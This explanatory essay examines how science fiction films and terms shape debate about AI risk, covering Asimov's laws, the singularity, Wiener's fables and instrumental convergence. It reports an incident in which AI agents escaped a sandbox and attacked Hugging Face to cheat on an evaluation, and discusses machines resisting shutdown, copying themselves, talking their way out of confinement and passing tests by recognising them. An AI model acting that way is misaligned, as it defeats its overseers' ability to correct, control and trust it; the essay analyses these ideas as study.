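# Science fiction in public thinking about AI: what it supplies and whether it makes AI risk seem unserious

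## Which stories do people have in mind when they talk about AI, and what is said to be wrong with that?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes a human mind, such as holding a conversation, recognising a face or planning a route. Writers and film-makers imagined such machines long before engineers could build any. Many people still picture AI through their stories, and discussions of it often mention the films *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*.

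Researchers and campaigners disagree about how science fiction films affect public debate about AI. Some value the films because they give people concepts for thinking about a technology that most of us cannot inspect. Others blame them because a warning that resembles a film plot is easy to dismiss as entertainment. Both could be right, since the same scene can introduce people to an idea and make them take it less seriously.

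### The films

The older model for all four is HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL runs a spacecraft's systems and talks with its crew. It appears on screen mostly as a camera lens with a red and yellow dot. It starts killing the astronauts, and the one who survives has to disconnect it.

The artificial beings in *Blade Runner* (1982) are replicants, synthetic humans that a corporation engineers to work in space colonies. They live only four years, and a few of them escape to Earth to demand longer lives from their maker. Their leader kills him, and later saves the policeman who has been hunting the group.

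The AI in *The Terminator* (1984) is Skynet, a computer network that gains intelligence and launches a nuclear war against humanity. When the human resistance is about to win, Skynet sends a killing machine that looks like a man back to 1984 to murder the mother of the resistance's future leader. Viewers learn of Skynet only from a soldier's account and spend most of the film watching the armed machine, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

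In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already defeated humanity. They grow humans in pods for energy and keep their minds occupied with a simulation of ordinary life at the end of the twentieth century. Programs called Agents police the simulation. In *Ex Machina* (2014), which is much smaller in scale, the head of a search-engine company has built a robot, Ava, with a woman's face, and he invites a young programmer to judge whether she is conscious. Ava wins the programmer's affection, uses him to escape, kills her maker and leaves the programmer locked in the house.

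Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, reads films such as *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina* as cautionary tales about AI that surpasses human intelligence. That reading fits the first two well. *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina* are at least as much about what makers owe to the beings they make, a theme Baker also notes, and the replicants and Ava are captives with a grievance. People who talk about these films as though they all told one story are usually thinking of Skynet, the hostile AI in *The Terminator*.

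### Where the stories come from

Stories about intelligent machines are far older than the computer. The earliest known story of something like AI is in Homer's *Iliad*, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Homer's machines are golden handmaids who serve the smith-god Hephaestus and cause no trouble. But medieval legends about scholars such as Roger Bacon, who was rumoured to have a bronze head that could answer any question, end in mishap and the destruction of the head. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), a young man falls in love with Olimpia and goes mad when he discovers that she is an automaton. Olimpia is a fairly direct forerunner of Ava.

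Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) set the pattern for the modern versions, although its monster is a living creature, not a machine. A man makes a being, loses control of it and suffers for it. The Czech writer Karel Čapek used the same plot in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", but with a whole class of artificial workers who rebel against their masters and wipe them out. The American writer Isaac Asimov called this fear the "Frankenstein complex" and, from the 1940s, wrote stories to counter it. His robots obey built-in laws: they may not harm a human, must follow orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority.

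Readers have sometimes mistaken Asimov's laws for real engineering principles. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, a researcher on the Cambridge project, says that a 100-page report by the US Navy referred to the laws, and calls this "slightly terrifying". The laws are meant to go wrong in interesting ways because, as Dihal points out, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story."

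This line of descent is Western. The Royal Society contrasts the T-800 from *The Terminator*, the figure people in the UK most often use to portray intelligent machines, with its counterpart in Japan, Doraemon, a plump, friendly blue robot cat. Japanese fiction also gives its machines bodies, but more often casts them as friends or tools. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. The contrast between the two countries is only suggestive, because the Royal Society offered it as a subject for future research. Its own announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), went further, contrasting Japanese helpers with the aggressors of "Western narratives" in general. The West also has plenty of friendly robots, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, but they rarely illustrate arguments about where AI is heading.

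### Four terms

A *rogue AI* is an AI system, in fiction or in a forecast, that acts against the people who are supposed to control it. HAL, Skynet and Ava are examples. *Superintelligence* is AI much more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. A rogue AI need not be superintelligent. Ava, for example, outwits two men, but that doesn't show she could outwit humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Baker quotes, warned in 2003 that picturing superintelligence as a sort of person is "a most fecund source of misconceptions", because people then underestimate how different it could be.

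An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The second kind is easy to overlook. *The Matrix* illustrates it, because its humans are alive in vast numbers but have lost their future.

The fourth term, *frame*, comes from the study of communication and means the choice of words, images and emphasis by which a writer or speaker suggests what an issue is about. In the Royal Society's example, people who present climate change as a problem of technology tend to look to technical remedies such as geoengineering, while people who present it as an environmental problem look to politics and human behaviour. Similarly, a newspaper can frame an article on AI as a story about killer machines by printing a metal skull beside it, or as a story about fairness by printing a photograph of a rejected loan application.

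### Useful concepts, or entertainment

The case for the stories starts with how little most people know about the workings of AI systems, which are hard to understand even for those who try. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) cites earlier research for the claim that people without firsthand experience of AI rely more on outside narratives than on their own analysis. Chatbots have since given many people that experience, so the argument is now weaker for everyday AI. It still holds for superintelligence, which people can only imagine because nobody has used it.

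Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar and one of the leaders of the Cambridge project, makes the strongest claim for fiction. She told the University of Cambridge that science fiction has already explored, in a sophisticated way, all the questions that people now raise about AI. She regards its novels and films as thought experiments and "an important dataset" that nobody should deride merely because it is fiction. But "dataset" overstates their value as evidence. A story can show that an outcome is conceivable and what it might be like to live through, but its author chose the ending, so even a thousand stories about an AI rebellion would not be evidence that one is more likely.

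Critics of these stories say they make warnings about AI easier to dismiss. A listener who hears that a machine might escape human control recognises the plot, and may decide that the speaker has seen too many films without considering the argument. Scientists were already contending with this in 2014, when Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote about the promise and implications of AI in *The Independent*, a British newspaper. A new Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, provided the occasion for the article, but the headline also distanced the subject from the film with the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?"

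Sceptics of AI risk also make use of its association with science fiction. Baker reports that the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Ng's argument is about timing and doesn't depend on the joke, but the joke works because a crowded Mars already sounds like science fiction.

### The complaint of 2018

The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre were the most influential bodies to examine these stories early on. Between May 2017 and May 2018 they held four workshops in Cambridge and London, with more than 150 participants from AI research, literary and film studies, journalism, government and industry. The Royal Society presented the outcome as the main conclusions of those discussions, with a focus on the English-speaking West. It said this was not a systematic review of the research, so the conclusions are best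 read as informed opinion.

One complaint was that fictional AI so often has a human body. It does because people take themselves as the standard of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because films need actors. This has produced hypersexualised figures, from the muscular T-800 to the conventionally beautiful Ava, and led the public to expect AI to have a body, when most AI is software without one. The Royal Society's *AI narratives*, the web page of the same project, describes the typical public idea of AI as "an embodied, super-human intelligence". The Royal Society argued that a debate about the future of work goes wrong if it deals only with robots that replace workers one for one and ignores new kinds of business.

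The other complaint was that popular stories depict extremes, either an end to disease and drudgery or enslavement and extinction, with little in between. An analysis of the subtitles of more than 100,000 films, presented at the workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in those about AI. The Royal Society worried that inflated hopes could create a bubble that damages confidence when it bursts, and that false fears could lead governments to over-regulate and draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

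How false the fears are depends on how soon the technology arrives. In 2018 the Royal Society judged that many stories dealt with things "decades if not centuries" from reality, but progress since then has made that look far too slow. By 2024, Baker already treated AI as having moved out of science fiction and become a real-world threat. The complaint about bodies holds up better because it does not depend on timing.

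The Royal Society thought the stories useful for inspiring researchers and opening up debate about possible futures, and it called any attempt to control public narratives neither achievable nor desirable. Some participants who knew the history of nuclear power said that public fear had done some good there, because it helped push engineers to build safety into their working culture. In 2023, a report from the University of Bristol's Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security and the arts charity Cheltenham Festivals still repeated the objections to human-like machines and to utopian or dystopian extremes.

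In 2018 the Royal Society objected, in effect, that people take the films too seriously. Those who warn of rogue AI tend to worry about the opposite, that the films keep people from taking the danger seriously enough. Critics of science fiction often cite these complaints as if they were one, but the two need different remedies, and evidence for one may count against the other.

### Accuracy, attitudes, news and credibility

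Much of the confusion arises when a critic shows that a film gets AI wrong, concludes that it misleads the public, and then blames it for making real dangers look silly, even though each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Judging a film's accuracy requires comparing it with the technology, not surveying its audience. A film can also be wrong in one respect and right in another. No serious forecast about AI includes time travel, but a film with time travel in it could still be right that a military computer network could escape control.

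Whether a portrayal of AI is accurate and whether it influences attitudes are separate questions. Stephen Cave and Dihal, whom Baker quotes, hold that portrayals matter "regardless of how accurate they are", because they form the background against which people judge real AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested one habit that critics often call misleading, describing AI systems in human terms. Their 815 participants read passages about AI with or without such language, and the wording made no substantial difference to what they thought of AI. A separate text that openly discussed the dangers of AI did shift opinion. The study shows that a description can be open to criticism as inaccurate and still barely change readers' views, but it used short pieces of factual prose, so it does not settle how films affect attitudes.

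Counting what journalists print measures the habits of newsrooms more directly than the views of readers. The Royal Society attributed part of the reliance on familiar images to time pressure and the need for advertising income. An editor who picks a picture of the Terminator shortly before a deadline may not find the film plausible, and may not expect readers to either.

Credibility is the hardest of the four to measure, because it can move in the opposite direction from attitudes. Someone might leave *Ex Machina* more afraid of AI and still think less of a scientist who mentions the film in an interview. A proper test would keep the warning the same, vary only how much it resembles a film, and ask people how much they believe the speaker. The 2018 workshops produced no such test. The Royal Society listed research it hoped to see next, including studies of press coverage and of what AI researchers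 read, but none of it would have measured whether people take a warning less seriously when it resembles fiction.

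## Which words and ideas about AI came from fiction?

Fiction has supplied names for AI, images of it and scenarios about it. A name only identifies something, and an engineer can work in robotics without knowing that the word "robotics" comes from a short story. An image gives people something to picture, such as a computer that becomes conscious. A scenario sets out causes and effects, so a reader can change one condition and work out what would happen instead. One such scenario is "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about a talisman that grants wishes in horrible ways. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used it to explain how an obedient machine could ruin its owner.

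### Robot and robotics

Karel Čapek took "robot" from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude, after his brother suggested the word, according to Wiktionary's entry on *robot*. The word appeared in English in 1920, when the title page of the play's first Czech edition included the English subtitle *Rossum's Universal Robots*. Lexicographers dated the first English use to 1923 until they found a scan of that title page, as the Internet Archive (2021) reported.

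English already had the word "robot" before Čapek used it. Nineteenth-century writers used it for a form of serfdom in Central Europe in which tenants paid their rent in forced labour, and a magazine of 1849 printed the cry "down with the robot!" The American Heritage Dictionary's entry for *robot* contrasts Čapek's robots, which are creatures of flesh, with the metal robots of later science fiction, such as C-3PO and R2-D2. Merriam-Webster's entry now covers both a machine that looks and acts human and a device that automatically performs complicated, often repeated tasks. The second definition includes a welding arm in a car factory, which resembles Čapek's rebels only in the work it does.

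The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *robotics* traces the word's first appearance to Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!", in the May 1941 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. The lexicographer Prucher writes in *Nine words you might think came from science* that robotics is one of very few real sciences to get its name from a science fiction story. Asimov probably did more than anyone else to turn robots from a plot device into a subject to be examined, since his characters are mostly engineers who have to find out why a machine is misbehaving.

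"Liar!" also contains an early version of the First Law of Robotics. Asimov set out all three laws in "Runaround" in March 1942 and, according to the SF Encyclopedia, credited his editor, John W. Campbell, as their co-creator. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans, and the Third requires it to protect itself. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the rest and forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

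People soon applied the laws to real machines. In December 1944, a writer in *Astounding* joked that the robot part of the wartime robot bomb was "a low-grade idiot among robots" and broke all three laws (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics*). The joke relied on readers knowing the laws less than three years after "Runaround" appeared.

### Singularity

Fiction is only part of the history of the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit and the equations stop giving useful results. In physics, such a point lies at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technological change in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them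 could not continue.

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, applied the term "singularity" to machine intelligence on a scientific panel in 1982 and then in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The *Omni* article, an opinion piece rather than a story, is the earliest source quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for the term. Vinge later explained that von Neumann had meant progress too fast to follow, whereas Vinge considered the creation of something smarter than a human to be the essential event.

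In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) expected the singularity to occur between 2005 and 2030. The paper also credited the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Both the word "singularity" and much of the argument therefore came from scientists. Fiction contributed a problem that writers faced when they tried to work out honestly what technology would do next. They kept reaching a point where their characters' world would depend on minds that no human author could imagine, which Vinge described as "an opaque wall across the future".

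The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. A character in Ken MacLeod's earlier novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) mocks the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", a line quoted in the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the singularity as a term that people had once associated mostly with science fiction.

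### Skynet, HAL and the Matrix

Both men were speaking shortly after an accident at OpenAI. An agent running on two of the company's models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. It reached the internet and, trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Within days journalists were calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day", as in ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, in Turkey's Hürriyet Daily News, described the phrase as "new shorthand".

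Shorthand here means using a film's title, or a name from it, in place of a description, and assuming the listener knows the story. Headline writers rely on it heavily, as in Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026). *From Homer to HAL* works as the title of a University of Cambridge article on its research project because HAL alone stands for all modern fiction about AI.

People who hear a term borrowed from fiction have to supply its meaning from memory, so the meaning drifts. In 2011 a writer in *The New Yorker* called the point at which AI equals human intelligence the "'Matrix' moment", though in the film the Matrix is a simulation. The writer apparently used the name only to suggest the general idea of machines getting the upper hand.

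"Skynet Day" is no more exact, since Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech, pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's models were trying to complete a task people had set them, and that the company could still shut them down. An older kind of story fits these facts much better.

### Wiener's fables

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine must stay under human control because it can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

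Wiener had two worries and illustrated each with a story. One was speed. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and it nearly drowns him before the master returns. In Wiener's altered version, the boy has to look up the charm for stopping the broom in his master's library, and he might drown before he finds it. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt, surrounded by unsold bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

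The other worry was literal obedience. In "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son, and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering £200 as consolation. The man gets exactly what he asked for, but he hadn't mentioned his son's safety because any human listener would have taken it for granted.

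Wiener applied this to nuclear war. Designers couldn't train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games, which have rules for deciding who wins. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win under the rules by sacrificing the nation's survival. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure of giving it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

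Readers can reason with these scenarios because they can remove one part and see whether the disaster still happens. If the apprentice knew the stopping charm, he would only get the floor wet. If the father could see how the paw would raise the money, he would cancel the wish. The instruction is still badly chosen in both cases, but it does much less damage because someone can intervene in time. The damage is worst when the purpose is wrong and nobody can correct it.

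The OpenAI accident follows the pattern of the monkey's paw, because the models were supposed to do well on a test and pursued that goal by a method nobody at the company would have approved. But OpenAI could still stop them, so it avoided the problem in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The word "Skynet" draws attention to neither the models' method nor OpenAI's ability to stop them.

### Rules that fail

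Wiener's stories are about magic, but Asimov gave a similar problem a scientific setting, with rules in place of wishes. In "Runaround" two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually, so the Second Law pushes the robot forward only weakly. Because the robot is expensive, its makers have strengthened the Third Law, which pushes it back from danger near the selenium pool. At a certain distance the two laws balance, and the robot runs in circles while the men run out of time. One of them finally walks into the deadly sunlight so that the First Law will override the other two and bring the robot to his rescue.

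Each of that robot's laws works as its designers intended, but the robot fails because nobody had thought to try the laws at that combination of strengths. In "Liar!", a robot that can read minds counts disappointment as harm, so it tells people comforting lies, which hurt them more than the truth would have. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid harm still has to decide what counts as harm, over what period and to whom.

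Vinge argued in 1993 that the laws might not protect people even if machines obeyed them. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than machines without such rules, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Vinge also doubted that physical confinement would work, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, Vinge argued, such prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. This argument depends heavily on the difference in speed, because a jailer who thinks as fast as the prisoner has a much better chance of preventing an escape.

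Asimov's stories are misleading in that his engineers nearly always work out what went wrong in time to fix it, which is a convention of the puzzle story. The sorcerer's apprentice in Wiener's example, who searches the library as the water rises, is a better guide to what happens when people are slower than their machines.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on who should pay for damage that robots cause. The first recital, or stated reason, in the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), cites Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion and his living statue, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot as evidence that people have long "fantasised" about building intelligent machines, usually with human features. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138,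 with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's record of the procedure.

Parliament's resolution also cited Asimov's laws and set out all four in a footnote, which dates "Runaround" a year too late. Parliament sensibly treated the laws as duties for the people who design, make and operate robots, reasoning that the laws "cannot be converted into machine code".

Two other passages contained ideas familiar from fiction, though fiction may not have been their source. Parliament's definition of a "smart robot" required at least some physical body, which excluded software that runs only on a server. Parliament also asked the Commission to consider six options for handling liability. One was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. For now, Parliament added, responsibility must lie with a human.

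In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed an open letter against the idea of electronic persons. They called the idea "nonsensical" and blamed a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (Euronews, 2018). They also complained that Parliament overrated what even the most advanced robots could do, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. Lawyers had been mocking the text since the month of the vote. In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), the writer could not tell "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator".

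The opening recital made that attack easy, but it is poor evidence of where the proposal came from. The law already treats companies as persons, so a legislator could think of electronic persons without reading Asimov. Most of the resolution deals with insurance, registration, safety at work and research funding. The European Union's 2024 AI Act does not make any machine a legal person.

### A company head and a film

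In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI. It begins with a scene from *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel, in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei takes his title from her answer and applies the question to humanity's position with AI.

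*Contact* may have suited Amodei's purpose because it is not about AI. The comparison locates the danger in the immaturity of the people who hold a new power, not in a hostile machine. But it is an image rather than a scenario. Most people get through adolescence, and the film gives no reason to think that civilisations usually do. At least one journalist took the essay seriously despite its film references. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than for its warnings.

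### Do borrowed words mislead?

Critics object that people who borrow a word from fiction also borrow false beliefs, such as the belief that AI has a body. Parliament's definition of a smart robot shows how easily that belief can enter a policy document, although Parliament had an obvious reason to mention bodies in a resolution about robots.

Another idea is that AI will "awaken" at a single moment. In 1993, Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake" and networks that may "wake up", and imagined startled researchers protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) kept the vocabulary of black holes ("we are past the event horizon") but described a change so gradual that daily life still seems fairly normal, whereas Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break. Two people can therefore agree that the singularity has arrived while disagreeing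 about almost everything that has happened. People waiting for a machine to wake up might also miss a slow loss of control.

The third false belief is that a powerful AI would be malicious. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that films had made "singularity" synonymous with a robot uprising, which nearly all serious writers on the subject reject, and that critics then attacked the film plot instead of the hypothesis. Films are not the only source of the confusion, because Eden also found that some writers used the word for machines overtaking humans and others for humans enhancing themselves, which is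 nearly the opposite.

The usual reply is that people describe every new technology in borrowed words. They called early cars "horseless carriages", and a "computer" was once a person who did calculations for a living. The technical vocabulary of AI is borrowed too, since "learning", "memory" and "intelligence" are words for what humans do. Old meanings also fade. Hardly anyone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner associates the word "robot" with serfs or rebellion.

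That reply is convincing for "robot", because people have had decades to look at real robots and adjust the word's meaning to fit. It is weaker for "Skynet" or "the singularity", because nobody can inspect a superintelligence to check whether the word fits. Wiener's fables avoid this problem because no one believes in enchanted brooms, so a listener knows at once which part of the story to discard. A military computer that launches missiles is plausible enough to leave the listener unsure which parts to discard.

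## How closely do the films match the dangers that researchers describe?

Most researchers who warn of rogue AI worry about machines with ordinary goals, not malicious ones. Their central argument, called *instrumental convergence*, is that AIs with very different goals would have the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Some of the films depict something close to this, and *The Terminator* is closer than many of the researchers admit.

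### A robot that plays chess

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrates the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Roboticists often answer safety worries by saying they can always unplug the machine. But Omohundro points out that an unplugged robot wins no games, so this one would expect to win more if it kept people away from the plug. If the roboticist kept trying to unplug it, the robot would do better still by killing the roboticist, and its goal includes no penalty for murder.

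Other subgoals follow in the same way. Computing power would improve the robot's play and money would pay for chess tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to resist an owner who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It even has a reason to copy itself onto other machines, in case somebody destroys the original.

Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it before it plays any of them. Doing nothing then costs it 100 games on average. If blocking the switch takes only as long as five games, blocking is the better choice. In general the robot resists whenever

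p × V > c

where p is the chance that someone will unplug it, V is the number of games it would otherwise win, and c is the cost of resisting. The formula has no term for what the robot thinks of its owner. V could just as well stand for paperclips or cured patients.

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which pairs it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, making the robot more intelligent would not end its single-minded pursuit of chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that the author's nine-year-old nephew easily explained the logic to friends, while some adults at lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

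In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows AI systems will pursue it, let alone that they will do so until they have permanently disempowered humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. In the chess example, similar concerns would weigh against resisting. If the designers make the robot count an injury to a person as a loss of 10,000 games, it will not hurt its owner to save 100 games.

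Omohundro also recommends building machines with cooperative goals, so he and Thorstad disagree mainly about how likely developers are to fail. Developers have certainly failed in small ways. Thorstad mentions a simulated agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head, but he replies that such cases involve very simple systems and that language models understand what people want. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model's answer to a question about ethics may not predict what it does when it is working on a task. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, even though they could presumably have explained why the attack was wrong.

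Gallow and Tarsney both consider an agent whose goals are picked at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased towards preserving its desires and leaving less to chance. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney asks which subgoals the agent would be more likely than not to pursue, and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that it would seek power. The claim often predicts little, however, because nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about what it wants. Tarsney's result is stronger for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so the argument is weakest for a household robot and strongest for something in Skynet's position, with a country's weapons already under its control.

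Instrumental convergence is only part of the case for an existential risk. Thorstad sets out a version of that case by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about the world before 2070, none of which requires robots, hatred or consciousness. The first two are that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. The last three are that some of the unsafe systems will seek power over people, that they will end up disempowering humanity altogether, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

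### The films beside the argument

The table compares this case with the four films and with *2001*, their older model.

| | Motive | Body | Capability | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' case | Almost any goal, with survival and power as means | None needed | Far above human | Disputed: hours to decades | Permanent loss of control, perhaps extinction |
| *2001* | Completing a mission | A spacecraft | Above human in some respects | Hours | Most of the crew dead, HAL disconnected |
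| *The Terminator* | Survival | A network with an army of robots | A "new order of intelligence", but an even fight | Weeks of learning, then a sudden attack | Nuclear war, with humans about to win |
| *The Matrix* | Energy | Machines and programs | Enough to simulate a world | Complete before the film starts | Humanity alive but captive |
| *Ex Machina* | Escape | A robot with a woman's face | Outwits two men | About a week | One man dead and one locked in |
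| *Blade Runner* | A longer life | Synthetic human bodies | Human, with greater strength | No takeover | Several deaths, society unchanged |

HAL's motive is the closest match. The astronauts discuss disconnecting it, which would endanger the mission as HAL understands it, so HAL kills them to protect the mission. The chess robot reasons the same way, but its goal is chess rather than a space voyage. Eden also considers HAL and Ava subtler and more rational than the machines in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

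The machines in *The Matrix* want a resource, which fits the argument, but Eden considers it highly unlikely that anyone would farm human bodies for electricity. An AI much more capable than humans would surely find a better source of power. The film's outcome is closer to what researchers describe, since humans have lost control permanently unless the hero can win it back.

Researchers disagree so much about speed that almost any film matches someone's forecast. Eden found accounts in which the decisive change takes a few hours and others in which it takes decades. The films differ from the research most consistently on capability. Because audiences want a contest, the humans in the films always have a chance, except in the unseen war before *The Matrix*.

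### What does Skynet want?

In March 2021 the host of *The Weeds*, a politics podcast, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and called it ridiculous to imagine that robots would "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. In a 2018 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn about superintelligence, the writer Sam Harris had likewise dismissed the idea of spontaneously malicious machines as "a cartoon fear". Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put the Terminator on every article and said that, in the real argument, "Everything here is supposed to be cause and effect."

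skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, quoted all three and then went back to the films' dialogue. In the first film, a soldier explains that the defence network "saw all people as a threat" and decided on extermination. The sequel gives more detail. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug", and Skynet fights back. Skluug concludes that Skynet acts to preserve itself, and suggests that the critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an Agent makes an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague.

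Judging by the quoted dialogue, skluug is right that Skynet doesn't act out of hatred. In the sequel, people try to unplug the machine and it stops them, which is almost exactly the sequence Omohundro describes. Eden calls Skynet malevolent and says the real risk comes from indifference, but a machine indifferent to human life would also kill people who threatened it.

The match is still incomplete. In instrumental convergence, survival is a means to some other goal, and no line of dialogue identifies such a goal for Skynet. A viewer could just as easily conclude that it woke up and wanted to live. The sequel encourages this reading by making self-awareness the turning point, whereas the chess robot needs only to predict what will happen if somebody unplugs it.

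Skluug admits other differences. Time travel is absurd, but people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are hardly asking about time travel. The film's war is too even, because there would be no film if humans had no chance, and skluug says this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator". Several readers objected that the danger lies in intelligence itself, and one expected no robot war at all because humans would lose at once. In *Followup on Terminator*, skluug accepted the criticism that the film makes killer robots misleadingly prominent.

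Another reader recommended a short story by Stuart Armstrong in which a Terminator shoots its way into a university to destroy a rival AI on a laptop. Before the Terminator can fire at the laptop, a message appears on the screen: "Spare me and I can help your master." The laptop has no arms, legs or weapons, and can survive only by offering something Skynet might want. Someone who has learned from *The Terminator* to look for danger in humanoid robots would overlook the laptop.

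People who try too hard to avoid the comparison can also make mistakes. Skluug discusses a Vox article that said an AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator* and drew on scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one scenario, AI systems seek influence, which the article interpreted as influence over people's minds. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example, so the scenario he intended was more like the film than the article suggested.

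### Ava and the replicants

*Ex Machina* is more about testing than extinction. Ava's maker asks a programmer to test whether she is conscious, but he really wants to know whether she can use the programmer to escape. She does so by working out what the programmer wants to see. Researchers have a similar problem with real systems. As Thorstad puts it, a system that wanted to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". A good test result may therefore mean either that the system is safe or that it has recognised the test.

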